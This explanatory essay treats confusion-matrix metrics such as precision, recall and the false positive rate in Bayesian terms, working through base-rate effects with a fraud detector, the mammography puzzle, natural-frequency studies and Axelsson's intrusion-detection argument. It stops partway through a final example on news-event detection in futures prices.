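# Bayesian Readings of the Confusion Matrix: What Precision, Recall and Related Metrics Say About Belief

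## The confusion matrix and the rates read from it

A confusion matrix is a table that counts a classifier's right and wrong answers on cases whose true class is already known. A classifier is any procedure that sorts cases into classes, such as a blood test, a spam filter or a customs officer's checklist. With two classes, the table has four cells, and most of the figures people quote about a classifier's quality, including precision and recall, are ratios of the counts in those cells.

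Bayesian statisticians treat a probability as a degree of belief, which evidence should raise or lower by a definite amount. The counts in a confusion matrix can serve as such evidence, but only for someone who knows which counts form the numerator and denominator of each ratio. These are easy to mix up because the ratios look alike and their names vary from field to field.

A case is *positive* if it actually has the property the classifier is meant to detect, and *negative* if it doesn't. A *flag* is the classifier's prediction that a case is positive. In the traditional names of the confusion matrix's four cells, however, "positive" and "negative" refer to the prediction. A *true positive* is a flagged positive, a *false positive* is a flagged negative, a *false negative* is an unflagged positive, and a *true negative* is an unflagged negative.

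A hypothetical detector flags messages that it classes as attempted fraud. Its makers run it on a *test set* of 2,000 messages that investigators have already labelled, 1,000 as fraudulent and 1,000 as honest. The results are as follows.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive (fraudulent) | 900 true positives | 100 false negatives | 1,000 |
| Negative (honest) | 10 false positives | 990 true negatives | 1,000 |
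| Total | 910 | 1,090 | 2,000 |

The term "confusion matrix" goes back to research on hearing. In *An Analysis of Perceptual Confusions Among Some English Consonants*, Miller and Nicely (1955) had listeners write down nonsense syllables heard through noise. They counted how often each spoken syllable led to each written one and entered the counts in 16-by-16 tables, which they called "confusion matrices". They wanted more than the usual score, the percentage of words heard correctly, because that score treats all mistakes as equivalent.

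### Which side holds the true class

The table above has the truth in its rows and the verdict in its columns. Many textbooks and programs do the opposite, and the arithmetic works equally well either way. Neth, Gradwohl and colleagues (2021) point out in *Perspectives on the 2 × 2 Matrix* that there is no standard layout. The same four counts can be arranged in 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 ways, depending on which question goes in the rows, which true class comes first and which verdict comes first. This applies to any count of cases on two yes-or-no questions, such as Titanic passengers by sex and survival. Karl Pearson, who pioneered the analysis of such tables, named them contingency tables.

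Software packages also lay out the matrix differently. The *confusion_matrix* function in scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, puts the true class in rows and lists class 0 before class 1, so true negatives are in the top left corner. *Create a confusion matrix*, the help page for the R package caret, puts predictions in rows, truth in columns and the event of interest first. MathWorks, the company that makes MATLAB, has used both layouts, with the predicted class in rows in *plotconfusion* and the true class in rows in *confusionchart*. The user who opened the forum thread *Difference between plotconfusion and Confusionmat function in MATLAB?* (2017) had run the same data through two MATLAB functions and found that the same three misclassified cases appeared on opposite sides of the diagonal.

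Misreading the layout of a confusion matrix produces wrong rates. In scikit-learn's arrangement, the fraud detector's top row is 990, 10 and its bottom row is 100, 900. Someone who expects true positives in the top left would report that the detector catches 99% of fraud and wrongly flags 10% of honest messages, when the correct figures are 90% and 1%. In caret, the same error can occur even if the user reads the table correctly. Caret treats the first of two classes as the positive one unless the user names another, and R sorts 0 before 1, so a user who codes fraud as 1 and accepts the defaults gets the rates for honest messages under the headings meant for fraud.

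The margins offer a quick check. The makers of the detector know that they put in 1,000 messages of each kind, so the side of the table whose totals are 1,000 and 1,000 holds the truth, and the side with 910 and 1,090 holds the verdicts. (The check tells the sides apart only when the two pairs of totals differ. In a balanced test like this one it cannot identify which class is which, and for that one needs the labels.)

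### Five rates and their denominators

Every rate in common use is a conditional probability, written P(A | B) and read "the probability of A given B". We calculate it from counts by dividing the number of cases in which both A and B hold by the number in which B holds.

*Recall* is the probability that a positive gets flagged. The detector flagged 900 of the 1,000 fraudulent messages, so its recall is 90%. The *false positive rate* is the probability that a negative gets flagged. The detector flagged 10 of the 1,000 honest messages, so its false positive rate is 1%. Doctors call recall *sensitivity*, and instead of the false positive rate they usually report its complement, *specificity*, which is the probability that a negative is not flagged. Here it is 99%.

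*Precision* conditions on the verdict instead of the true class. It is the probability that a flagged case is positive. Of the 910 flagged messages, 900 were fraudulent, so precision is 98.9%. The *negative predictive value* is the probability that an unflagged case is negative, which is 990 out of 1,090, or 90.8%. *Accuracy* is the share of all verdicts that were correct, (900 + 990) out of 2,000, or 94.5%. It conditions only on the case being in the test.

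| Rate | Name in medicine | Conditional probability | Denominator | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Sensitivity | P(flag \| positive) | 1,000 positives | 90% |
| False positive rate | One minus specificity | P(flag \| negative) | 1,000 negatives | 1% |
| Precision | Positive predictive value | P(positive \| flag) | 910 flagged cases | 98.9% |
| Negative predictive value | The same | P(negative \| no flag) | 1,090 unflagged cases | 90.8% |
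| Accuracy | The same | P(correct verdict \| tested case) | 2,000 cases | 94.5% |

Precision and recall share a numerator, the 900 true positives, but precision divides it by the number of flags and recall by the number of positives, so they are equal only when those two counts match. In this test the gap is modest because the 910 flags are close in number to the 1,000 positives. That closeness depends on the make-up of the test set and may not hold for others.

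You can't reliably infer a metric's denominator from its name. "True positive rate" is a standard synonym for recall, but the documentation of an older MATLAB function, which MathWorks plans to remove, defines it as true positives divided by "all output positives" (all flagged cases), which is precision. By this definition the fraud detector has a true positive rate of 98.9%, where nearly everyone else would report 90%. Stating the conditional probability or the two counts avoids this confusion.

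Accuracy has the same fault that Miller and Nicely found in their listeners' percentage score, which is that it counts all errors alike. The detector made 110 mistakes, and 100 of them were misses. A second detector that missed only 10 fraudulent messages but flagged 100 honest ones would also have an accuracy of 94.5%, with a recall of 99% and a false positive rate of 10%. The difference would matter to a bank that blocks every flagged message, because the second detector would block ten times as many honest ones.

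### What the testers chose

Two features of the table reflect decisions by people, and both affect the rates.

The *base rate*, which doctors call *prevalence*, is the share of positives among the cases examined. It is 50% here because the makers of the test set collected equal numbers of fraudulent and honest messages. Testers often do this for convenience, because if only one message in a thousand were fraudulent, they would have to label about a million to find a thousand examples. The messages that the detector processes in use may have a very different share of fraud. Recall and the false positive rate each come from a single row of the table, so they don't change with the base rate as long as the kinds of fraudulent and honest messages stay the same. Precision, negative predictive value and accuracy combine both rows, so they depend on the base rate. Accuracy, for example, is the average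 of 90% (correct verdicts among positives) and 99% (correct verdicts among negatives), weighted by each class's share of the test set.

caret takes account of this by letting the user supply a prevalence other than the one in the data. The package then works out the positive predictive value from the supplied figure, while its formula for precision still uses the raw counts. Two terms that are synonyms everywhere else can therefore appear in one printout with different values.

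The other decision is the *threshold*. Most classifiers give each case a score and flag the case if its score exceeds a cut-off that a person has picked. A confusion matrix describes a classifier at one threshold, so changing the threshold changes the matrix. The tutorial *Taking the Confusion out of the Confusion Matrix* (2016) illustrates this with invented scores that follow two bell curves, centred on 0.25 for negatives and 0.75 for positives, each with a standard deviation of 0.25. At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier flags about 84% of positives and 16% of negatives. At 0.75, it flags 50% of positives and about 2% of negatives.

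Raising the threshold can only remove flags, so recall and the false positive rate both fall or stay the same. Precision usually rises, but it can fall if the removed flags are mostly correct. A threshold low enough to flag everything has perfect recall, and the threshold with the highest precision typically flags almost nothing, so neither extreme is useful in practice. A claim that a detector "has 90% recall" refers to its recall at the threshold used in the test.

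### Three numbers fix the table

With so many rates in circulation, it is natural to ask how many of them are really separate facts. The answer is three. Call the base rate b, recall r and the false positive rate f. Each cell's share of all cases is then a product:

- true positives: b × r
- false negatives: b × (1 − r)
- false positives: (1 − b) × f
- true negatives: (1 − b) × (1 − f)

For the fraud detector, b is 0.5, r is 0.9 and f is 0.01, so the shares are 0.45, 0.05, 0.005 and 0.495. Multiplying them by 2,000 gives the original counts of 900, 100, 10 and 990. Every other rate can be computed from the shares. For example, precision is the first share divided by the sum of the first and third, 0.45 / 0.455, or 98.9% as before.

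Three numbers determine every rate because the table holds four counts and no rate depends on their total. *Taking the Confusion out of the Confusion Matrix* also arrives at three, starting from twelve quantities: the shares of positives and negatives, the shares of flagged and unflagged cases, four probabilities of a verdict given the truth, and four probabilities of the truth given a verdict. The shares of positives and negatives and the four probabilities of a verdict given the truth form three pairs that each add up to one, so only three of these six quantities are free. The other six follow from them. The probabilities of the truth given a verdict come from Bayes' theorem, which turns P(flag | positive) into P(positive | flag).

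The share of cases flagged, precision and negative predictive value also determine the whole table, since they divide the same 2,000 messages first by verdict and then by truth. The trio b, r and f is more convenient because it separates the population from the classifier, with b describing the collected cases and r and f describing the detector at a given threshold.

Many papers report only precision and recall, which do not determine the false positive rate because neither uses the true negatives. Suppose the makers of the fraud detector had tested it on 100,000 honest messages instead of 1,000, and it had still flagged only 10 of them. Recall would still be 900 out of 1,000 and precision 900 out of 910, but the false positive rate would be 0.01% instead of 1%. For someone screening a million honest messages, that is the difference between about 100 wrongful flags and about 10,000. A reader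 who also knows the base rate of the test set can work out the missing true negative cell.

### Two questions for a Bayesian

When the detector is in use and flags a message that no investigator has looked at, we can ask how probable it is that the message is fraudulent. We treat b, r and f as known, so the uncertainty is only about this one message. A Bayesian answer starts from a *prior*, the probability of fraud assigned before the flag, and arrives at a *posterior*, the probability after taking the flag into account. Precision has the right form for a posterior because it is the probability of a positive given a flag, but the 98.9% from the test may not be the right number for this message.

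The other question is how probable different values of the detector's true rates are, given the counts. The detector caught 900 of 1,000 fraudulent messages, but it might have caught 893 or 911 of another thousand gathered in the same way. The 90% is therefore an estimate of an unknown recall, and the 1% false positive rate is an estimate that rests on only ten flagged messages. Textbook definitions tend to leave this question out because, as *Taking the Confusion out of the Confusion Matrix* complains, they present each metric as a ratio of counts and ignore statistical fluctuation. The size of the test, which dropped out of every rate above, matters here. Catching nine of ten fraudulent messages also gives a recall of 90%, but that estimate is less certain than one from a thousand messages.

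## Precision as a posterior belief, recall as a likelihood

Someone who knows only that a message came from the fraud detector's test set should give it a 50% chance of being fraudulent, because half the messages there are. If the detector then flags the message, that person should move to a different figure, which Bayes' theorem supplies. The theorem follows from the fact that we can work out the probability of two things both being true in either order. For a hypothesis H and a piece of evidence E, P(H and E) equals P(H) × P(E | H), and it also equals P(E) × P(H | E). Setting the two products equal and dividing by P(E) gives

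P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / P(E)

Here H is "the message is fraudulent" and E is "the detector flagged it". Each term then corresponds to a quantity from the confusion matrix. (The *likelihood* of a hypothesis is the probability that the evidence would turn up if the hypothesis were true.)

| Term in Bayes' theorem | Quantity for a flagged case | Value in the test set |
|---|---|---|
| Prior, P(H) | Base rate, b | 0.5 |
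| Likelihood if the case is positive, P(E \| H) | Recall, r | 0.9 |
| Likelihood if the case is negative, P(E \| not H) | False positive rate, f | 0.01 |
| Normalising term, P(E) | Share of cases flagged, b·r + (1 − b)·f | 0.455 |
| Posterior, P(H \| E) | Precision | 0.989 |

The share of cases flagged is the sum of two cells of the table, the true positives (b·r) and the false positives ((1 − b)·f). Precision is the true positives' share divided by that sum:

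precision = b·r / (b·r + (1 − b)·f)

For the test set this is 0.45 / 0.455, the same 98.9% that the counts gave.

*Taking the Confusion out of the Confusion Matrix* sets out the same correspondence, but recommends it mainly as an aid to memory, since one can understand the metrics without the theorem. That is true if someone has counted the true and false positives. Otherwise, the formula gives the precision to expect among unlabelled cases, provided we can estimate b, r and f.

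### The odds form

The theorem is easier to use in terms of *odds*, the probability of a claim divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 75% corresponds to odds of 3, usually spoken as "3 to 1". The probability that a flagged case is positive is b·r divided by the share flagged, and the probability that it is negative is (1 − b)·f divided by the same share. When we divide one by the other, the share flagged cancels out:

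posterior odds = b / (1 − b) × r / f = prior odds × r / f

In the test set the prior odds are 1, since fraudulent and honest messages are equally common, and r/f is 0.9 / 0.01 = 90. The posterior odds are therefore 90 to 1, which matches the 900 true positives and 10 false positives. We convert odds to a probability by dividing them by one plus the odds, which gives 90/91, or 98.9% again.

The odds form separates what one believed before the flag from the flag's contribution, the *likelihood ratio* r/f. A flag makes fraud more probable only if r is larger than f. A detector that flagged messages by tossing a coin would have r and f both equal to 50%, so the ratio would be 1 and the precision would equal the base rate.

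The same calculation works for a message that the detector does not flag. Its likelihood ratio is (1 − r)/(1 − f), or 0.1/0.99, so the odds of fraud fall from 1 to about 0.1. That is a probability of 9.2%, which matches the test set, where 100 of the 1,090 unflagged messages were fraudulent.

### Why recall is not a belief about a flagged case

Recall is a reasonable degree of belief for someone who knows that a message is fraudulent but hasn't seen the detector's verdict. An investigator who has proved that a message is fraudulent, and is about to run it through the detector, should be 90% confident of seeing a flag. Someone looking at a flagged message knows the verdict but not whether the message is fraudulent. The 90% is a degree of belief about the verdict, so it can't be that person's degree of belief that the message is fraudulent.

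The probabilities that one person gives to "fraudulent" and "honest" for the same message must add up to 100%, as 98.9% and 1.1% do. Recall and the false positive rate add up to 91%, but they don't have to reach any particular total because they describe two different groups of messages. A detector that flagged every message would have a recall of 100%, but its flags would give us no evidence about which messages were fraudulent.

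Mistaking P(A | B) for P(B | A) is called the *inverse fallacy*, or confusion of the inverse. It is easy to avoid when the subject is familiar. Nearly all surgeons have a university degree, but nobody infers that nearly all graduates are surgeons. It is harder to avoid with classifiers, partly because a balanced test set can hide it. If b is 0.5 and the detector errs equally often on both classes, so that f = 1 − r, the formula for precision reduces to r. On such a test set, a detector that catches 90% of fraud and wrongly flags 10% of honest messages has a precision of 90%. A reader who confuses the two metrics will get the right number there, but may make the same mistake on data where precision and recall differ.

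### The mammography problem

The best-known example of the fallacy comes from medicine. Eddy (1982), in *Probabilistic reasoning in clinical medicine*, studied how physicians use a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, to decide whether to biopsy a possibly malignant mass. His example is based on test results from 475 malignant and 1,105 benign lesions, which Brilliant's *Bayesian Theory in Science and Math* quotes. The mammograms gave the correct diagnosis for 79.2% of the malignant lesions and 90.4% of the benign ones, a recall of about 80% and a false positive rate of 9.6%.

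Later experimenters turned this into a standard puzzle. *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks* (Hoffrage, Krauss and colleagues, 2015) gives it in full. A 40-year-old woman has a routine screening mammogram. The probability that a woman in her position has breast cancer is 1%. If she has it, the probability that the mammogram flags her is 80%, and if she doesn't, it is 9.6%. The mammogram flags her. What is the probability that she has cancer?

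The formula gives

(0.01 × 0.8) / (0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.096) = 0.008 / 0.103 = 7.8%

In odds, the prior is 1 to 99 and the likelihood ratio is 0.8 / 0.096, or about 8.3. The posterior odds are about 8.3 to 99, which again comes to 7.8%. The flag raises the probability of cancer nearly eightfold, but from only 1%. Among 1,000 such women, 10 have cancer, and the test flags 8 of them. It also flags about 95 of the 990 who don't have cancer. So about 103 women are flagged, and 8 of them have cancer.

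Eddy found that about 95 out of 100 physicians estimated the probability of cancer given a flag at around 75%. He thought they had confused it with the probability of a flag given cancer, which they knew to be about 80%. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer points out in an article for the Association for Psychological Science that Eddy's survey was informal. When Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage later tested physicians more systematically, they found less agreement, with estimates ranging from 1% to 90%.

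An answer of 75% may also have sounded right because it is close to the precision in the series of lesions behind the puzzle. If the percentages hold, the mammograms correctly flagged about 376 malignant lesions and wrongly flagged about 106 benign ones, so 78% of the flagged lesions were malignant. But 30% of all the lesions in that series were malignant, compared with 1% of the women in the puzzle, so 75% was about ten times too high for the woman.

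### What happens when people are asked

In 1978, Casscells and colleagues had asked a similar question of 20 interns, 20 fourth-year students and 20 attending physicians at four of Harvard's teaching hospitals. If a disease affects one person in 1,000 and a test for it has a false positive rate of 5%, what is the chance that a person who tests positive has the disease, given no information about their symptoms? Only 18% gave the correct answer, about 2%. That answer assumes that the test's recall is 100%, which the question doesn't state. In a group of 1,000, the test would then flag the one person who is ill and about 50 who are not. Any lower recall would make the probability smaller, so the omission can't excuse a high answer.

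*The Base-Rate Neglect Cognitive Bias in Data Science*, by Koby Mike and Orit Hazzan in Communications of the ACM, moves this question to machine learning. Mike and Hazzan asked 98 students in data science or machine learning courses about a classifier that flags every photo of a lion but also 5% of photos of other animals, when one photo in 1,000 shows a lion. Given seven options, 39% of the students picked the right one, "about 2%", and 32% picked "about 95%". The classifier's specificity, the probability that it doesn't flag a photo without a lion, is 95%, so the students who chose that figure seem to have committed the inverse fallacy with the other row of the table.

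Mike and Hazzan suggest that their students did better than the Harvard group because they could choose from a list and probably knew more probability theory. More than half of those who answered correctly cited Bayes' theorem. But training doesn't always prevent the mistake, since the article itself describes the false positive rate as the probability that a photo flagged as a lion doesn't contain one. That probability is one minus precision, which is about 98% here, while the false positive rate is 5%.

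The most widely quoted result comes from 160 gynaecologists whom Gigerenzer questioned at a continuing education course in 2007. He gave them a base rate of 1%, a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 9%, and asked what to tell a woman with a positive mammogram. Scientific American's *Knowing Your Chances* lists the four answers they could choose from: the probability of cancer is about 81%, nine out of ten women with a positive mammogram have cancer, one in ten has it, or the probability is about 1%. The right answer is one in ten, and 21% of the doctors chose it, slightly fewer than the 25% expected from random guessing.

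Sixty per cent of the doctors wrongly chose 90% or 81%. The first is the recall and the second is the recall minus the false positive rate, so neither uses the base rate. According to *What are natural frequencies?* (Gigerenzer, 2011), another 19% answered 1%, which is the base rate. Those doctors made the opposite mistake and treated the mammogram as if it carried no information.

Gigerenzer then taught the doctors to turn the percentages into counts, as in the example of 1,000 women above. By the end of the session, 87% got the answer right. This is a large change, but the doctors were tested immediately after a lesson on this kind of question, and the published accounts describe no control group.

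### Neglect of base rates, or badly presented numbers

Psychologists disagree about why people get these questions wrong. Some see a general deficiency in human statistical reasoning, while others blame the way problems present their numbers (Bruckmaier, Krauss and colleagues, 2021, *Tversky and Kahneman's Cognitive Illusions*).

The first view goes back to Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who wrote in 1972 that man, in judging evidence, "is not Bayesian at all". In one experiment, they tested whether people use base rates. They told some participants that a set of personality descriptions came from 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and told others that they came from 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. Both groups then read a description that fitted the stereotype of an engineer. They gave much the same probability that the person was an engineer, although the prior odds differed by a factor of more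 than five.

The lion question fits this account, and so do the 60% of gynaecologists whose answer did not reflect the base rate, but the 19% who reported the base rate unchanged do not. Gigerenzer (2015), in *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism*, also objects to the engineer experiment, because a base rate is relevant to a description only if the description was drawn at random from the group, and the experimenters had made the descriptions up. When other researchers let participants draw the descriptions from an urn, the neglect largely disappeared. Participants in the original experiment may therefore have had some reason to ignore the proportions.

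The second view rests on experiments that present the same facts as *natural frequencies* instead. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage use this term for counts that track one group of people by whether they have the disease and whether the test flags them, such as "10 of 1,000 women have cancer, the test flags 8 of those 10, and it also flags 95 of the other 990". A lone "1 in 10" doesn't qualify, because the counts have to share a starting group.

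Hoffrage and colleagues report that 48 experienced physicians estimated the probability of colon cancer after a positive screening test. The base rate was 0.3%, the recall 50% and the false positive rate 3%, so the right answer was about 5%. Of the 24 physicians who received these percentages, one gave that answer or one close to it. Of the 24 who received the same information as counts, 16 did. Scientific American describes a study of screening for Down's syndrome in which 1 of 21 obstetricians succeeded with probabilities and 13 of 20 with counts.

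These groups are small, and the typical effect is more modest. In a meta-analysis of 35 studies with 9,611 participants, about 4% solved such problems when the numbers were given as probabilities and about 24% when they were given as natural frequencies, so most people still failed with natural frequencies. Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018) set out to explain these averages in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*.

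Weber and colleagues found that many people who received counts converted them back into percentages, then got lost in the formula that the counts would have let them avoid. They suggest that this is habit, since German pupils spend years learning to solve such problems with probabilities and may suspect that simple counting isn't proper mathematics. If they are right, some of the remaining failures also have to do with how people learned to handle numbers, though this doesn't show that all of them do.

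### What the counts do for the reader

The counts help because they leave less to calculate, as Gigerenzer's 2011 article explains. A recall of 80% is a rate per hundred women with cancer, and a false positive rate of 9.6% is a rate per hundred women without it. Neither rate reflects that the second group is 99 times the size of the first, so the solver has to multiply each rate by its group's base rate. The counts 8 and 95 already reflect the group sizes, so the solver only has to add and divide.

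*How general is the natural frequency effect?* (Stegmüller, Binder and Krauss, 2024) provides some support for this explanation over the stronger idea that people have a special affinity for counts. Participants judged how often two things occur together, such as how many women both have cancer and receive a flag, which doesn't require inverting anything. The general advantage of counts disappeared, and people seemed to do better with probabilities when they read the answer from a two-by-two table.

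People who solve the puzzle with counts never have to think of the base rate, because whoever prepared the counts has already included it. Their success shows that they can do the last steps of a Bayesian calculation, but not whether they would remember the base rate if they had to supply it. The format matters a great deal, but the experiments on format don't refute the claim that people neglect base rates, because using counts may simply remove the opportunity to neglect them.

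Training is a better test of that, because a trained person has to combine the percentages without help. Feufel, Keller and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting for insight and/or boosting for agency?*, tested 577 medical students before and after a one-hour lesson on turning probabilities into natural frequencies. The share of correct answers rose from 36% to 64% on a question that stated probabilities, and from 68% to 89% on one that already stated counts.

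The before-and-after figures are more informative than the gap between the two formats, because each format was used for a different question. One question was about the probability that a man in a small town sings in the choir. The other was about the probability that a poisonous mushroom is red, and it included irrelevant percentages for brown and white mushrooms. The mushroom question might have been harder in any format. However, the students answered the same two questions twice within about an hour, so some of the improvement could come from familiarity.

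Gigerenzer's 2015 article cites a study in which people trained with natural frequencies showed no sign of forgetting after three months, while people taught to put probabilities into Bayes' formula usually forget. He also cites a study of 135 schoolchildren in Beijing, in which most of the sixth-graders could solve Bayesian problems stated in counts, but none of the children could solve any stated in conditional probabilities. Gigerenzer is a leading member of one of the two camps and took part in several of the studies he cites, but results like the last one are hard to reconcile with the idea that people can't learn this kind of reasoning.

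The training results matter more than the format results to someone reading about a classifier, since developers normally publish rates and leave the reader to supply the base rate. The counts in a confusion matrix are natural frequencies only if the testers drew cases from the population of interest and accepted whatever numbers of positives and negatives they got. The makers of the fraud detector collected 1,000 of each, so anyone who calculates precision as 900/910 has adopted a base rate of 50%, perhaps without noticing. To get natural frequencies for the messages that the detector handles in use, one has to build a new table by imagining, say, 100,000 of those messages, dividing them into fraudulent and honest in the expected proportion, and applying the 90% rate to the fraudulent ones and the 1% rate to the honest ones.

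## How precision changes with the base rate

Suppose one in 1,000 of the messages the fraud detector handles in use is fraudulent, and its recall stays at 90% and its false positive rate at 1%. A million messages then contain 1,000 fraudulent and 999,000 honest ones, and the rest of the table follows from the two rates.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive (fraudulent) | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
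| Negative (honest) | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,890 | 989,110 | 1,000,000 |

Precision is 900 out of 10,890, or 8.3%, compared with 98.9% on the test set. The detector is the same, but honest messages now outnumber fraudulent ones by 999 to 1, so the 1% of honest messages it wrongly flags are about eleven times as many as the 90% of fraudulent messages it catches.

The same two rates give these figures at other base rates:

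| Base rate | Prior odds | Posterior odds after a flag | Precision | False flags per true flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 to 1 | 90 to 1 | 98.9% | 0.01 |
| 1 in 10 | 1 to 9 | 10 to 1 | 90.9% | 0.1 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 to 99 | 0.91 to 1 | 47.6% | 1.1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 to 999 | 0.09 to 1 | 8.3% | 11 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 to 9,999 | 0.009 to 1 | 0.9% | 111 |

As the base rate drops, precision falls slowly at first, by eight percentage points between one in two and one in ten, then by 43 points between one in ten and one in 100. A flag is as likely to be wrong as right when the prior odds equal 1 to 90, the inverse of the likelihood ratio, which is a base rate of about 1.1%. Well below that point, precision is roughly proportional to the base rate, because the number of true flags shrinks with the base rate while the number of false flags hardly changes. From one in 1,000 to one in 10,000,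 true flags fall tenfold, while false flags go from 9,990 to 9,999 per million.

Other metrics improve as the base rate falls. Negative predictive value rises from 90.8% at the top of the table to 99.99% at one in 1,000, where only about one unflagged message in 9,900 is fraudulent. Accuracy rises from 94.5% to 99%, but a detector that never flagged anything would be 99.9% accurate on the same messages.

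### Converting a published precision

A reader often knows a detector's precision on someone else's test set and wants to know what it would be elsewhere. The odds form of Bayes' theorem, in which the precision odds are the base-rate odds times r/f, gives a short rule for this. If recall and the false positive rate are the same in both places, so is r/f, and the precision odds change by the same factor as the base-rate odds:

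precision odds (new) = precision odds (test) × base-rate odds (new) / base-rate odds (test)

For the fraud detector, the precision odds on the test set are 90 and the base-rate odds are 1. At a base rate of one in 1,000, the base-rate odds are 1/999, so the precision odds are 90/999, or about 0.09. This corresponds to the 8.3% precision in the table.

The rule is most useful when a paper omits the false positive rate. Suppose a paper reports a precision of 95% on a test set where one case in five is positive, and a reader expects one in 100 to be. The precision odds are 19, the old base-rate odds are 1/4 and the new ones are 1/99. The new precision odds are therefore 19 × 4/99, or 0.77, which gives a precision of 43%. The reader can't do this conversion without the test set's base rate.

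Williams (2020), in *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves*, derives the same dependence from the ratio of positives to negatives and remarks that it does not seem to be well known. To test it, he trained a classifier on simulated data, ran it on 5,000 positives and 5,000 negatives, and used the results to calculate its precision at each level of recall if there were only 500 positives. The calculated curve agreed well with the one he measured on a test set of that composition. *Master your Metrics with Calibration* (2019) proposes using this conversion to report precision at one fixed reference base rate, so that researchers can compare results from data sets with different proportions of positives.

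The rule doesn't work for a test set without negatives, because the precision odds and the base-rate odds are both infinite. If the test set has negatives but the detector flags none of them, the rule gives a precision of 100% at every base rate. This is correct if the detector's false positive rate is exactly zero, but a finite test can't establish that.

### The false positive rate a target requires

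One can also run the calculation backwards and ask how low the false positive rate has to be for a chosen precision. Rearranging the odds form gives

f = r × base-rate odds / target precision odds

For a precision of 50%, the target odds are 1. With a recall of 90% and a base rate of one in 1,000, the false positive rate f must be 0.9/999, or about 0.09%, which is about one-eleventh of the fraud detector's 1%. For a precision of 90%, the target odds are 9, so f must be about 0.01%.

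Raising the fraud detector's recall would improve its precision much less than lowering its false positive rate could. When one message in 1,000 is fraudulent, catching all the fraud while still flagging 1% of honest messages would raise precision only from 8.3% to 9.1%. Keeping recall at 90% and cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% would raise it to 47%. Recall cannot exceed 100%, so raising it can add little precision, whereas the false positive rate can in principle keep falling.

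### Axelsson's argument about intrusion detection

Axelsson applied this arithmetic to software that monitors a computer system for break-ins in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). He imagined a small site with a few tens of workstations and a couple of dozen users, whose computers write about 1,000,000 log entries a day. He assumed two attempted intrusions a day and estimated, from an earlier study of real break-ins, that each would affect ten entries. The base rate is therefore 20 entries in a million, or 2 in 100,000. He then grouped every ten entries into one event, giving 100,000 events a day, of which two are intrusions.

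With a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000, the software raises about one false alarm a day. If it catches both intrusions, about 66% of its alarms are real, and with a more realistic recall of 70%, 58% are. At a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, it raises 100 false alarms a day, and precision is about 2% even with perfect recall. The fraud detector's rates, which look good on a balanced test set, would produce about 1,000 false alarms a day on this traffic and fewer than two real ones.

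Axelsson concluded that such software is limited by its ability to suppress false alarms, and that designers should judge the number of false alarms against the number of intrusions they expect. He wanted at least half of the alarms to be real because his imaginary site had one security officer, who would soon learn to ignore a system that was usually wrong. He based this prediction on studies of operators in settings such as power stations and paper mills, and nobody had tested it in computer security.

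The assumed traffic is the weakest part of the argument, and he himself called the probabilities subjective. But the conclusion holds even if that assumption is fairly far off. With 20 intrusions a day instead of two, and a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, at most 17% of the alarms would be real.

Whether any detector could meet the requirement was less clear. In the conference version of the paper, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) doubted that even software working from fixed rules about forbidden behaviour could reach a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000. By 2000 he could compare results from published tests. Detectors that flag whatever is unusual for a user mostly missed the target by orders of magnitude, but a few of the best systems came close. He was wary of some of these results because the test used simulated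 traffic, whose harmless part may have varied too little to cause the false alarms that real traffic would.

Two decades later the gap remained. Erbacher (2022) reports in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* that false positive rates for detectors that don't rely on known attack patterns had improved about tenfold at best, while the volume of data had grown much more. In Erbacher's example, a network receives 2.5 terabytes a day (a figure from 2011), and a detector that wrongly flags 0.37% of data packets raises about 443,000 false alarms an hour. If an analyst can examine 12 alarms an hour, each shift needs almost 37,000 analysts.

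He meant this only as an order-of-magnitude estimate, which assumes that someone examines every flagged packet separately. Defenders of these detectors reply that analysts can dismiss most false alarms at a glance. Erbacher answers that nobody has checked, because researchers report the number of false alarms but rarely look at what they consisted of.

### Why a test with few negatives reveals so little

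A detector's makers can miss a problem of this size if their test set contains very few negatives. Suppose three hypothetical fraud detectors, each with a recall of 90%, are tested on 990 fraudulent messages and 10 honest ones. Each should catch about 891 of the fraudulent messages. The first has a false positive rate of 1% and the second has 50%. The third has 90%, the same as its recall, so its flags carry no information about whether a message is fraudulent.

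| False positive rate | Expected false flags in the test | Precision in the test | Precision at 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1 | 99.99% | 8.3% |
| 50% | 5 | 99.4% | 0.18% |
| 90% | 9 | 99.0% | 0.1% |

The detectors range from good to worthless, but their test precisions are within one percentage point of each other. The formula multiplies the false positive rate by the share of negatives, so when that share is close to zero, the product is close to zero whatever the false positive rate. If every case in the test set is positive, any detector that flags anything has 100% precision.

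### One detector on three pools of price data

This happened to a detector described in *Prevalence Determines Precision* (Huang, Wan and Ou, 2026). It searched the prices of futures on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, for moments when economic news had come out, and flagged any stretch in which prices moved far enough in two minutes. Everything it flagged went into a data set of news events. Users of such data sets normally can't tell which entries are false, but Huang and colleagues could check every flag against the official release dates.

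The detector had run on three pools of candidate dates. The first followed the Federal Reserve's published meeting calendar, and every date in it was a real event. The second held the first Friday of each month, when the government usually publishes employment figures. The third held the sixth to sixteenth business days of each month, a range that includes the inflation report but consists mostly of days without one.

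| Pool | Candidates | Base rate | True flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve calendar | 140 | 1.00 | 126 | 0 | 1.000 |
| First Fridays | 200 | 0.82 | 111 | 11 | 0.910 |
| Business days 6 to 16 | 1,569 | 0.105 | 109 | 487 | 0.183 |

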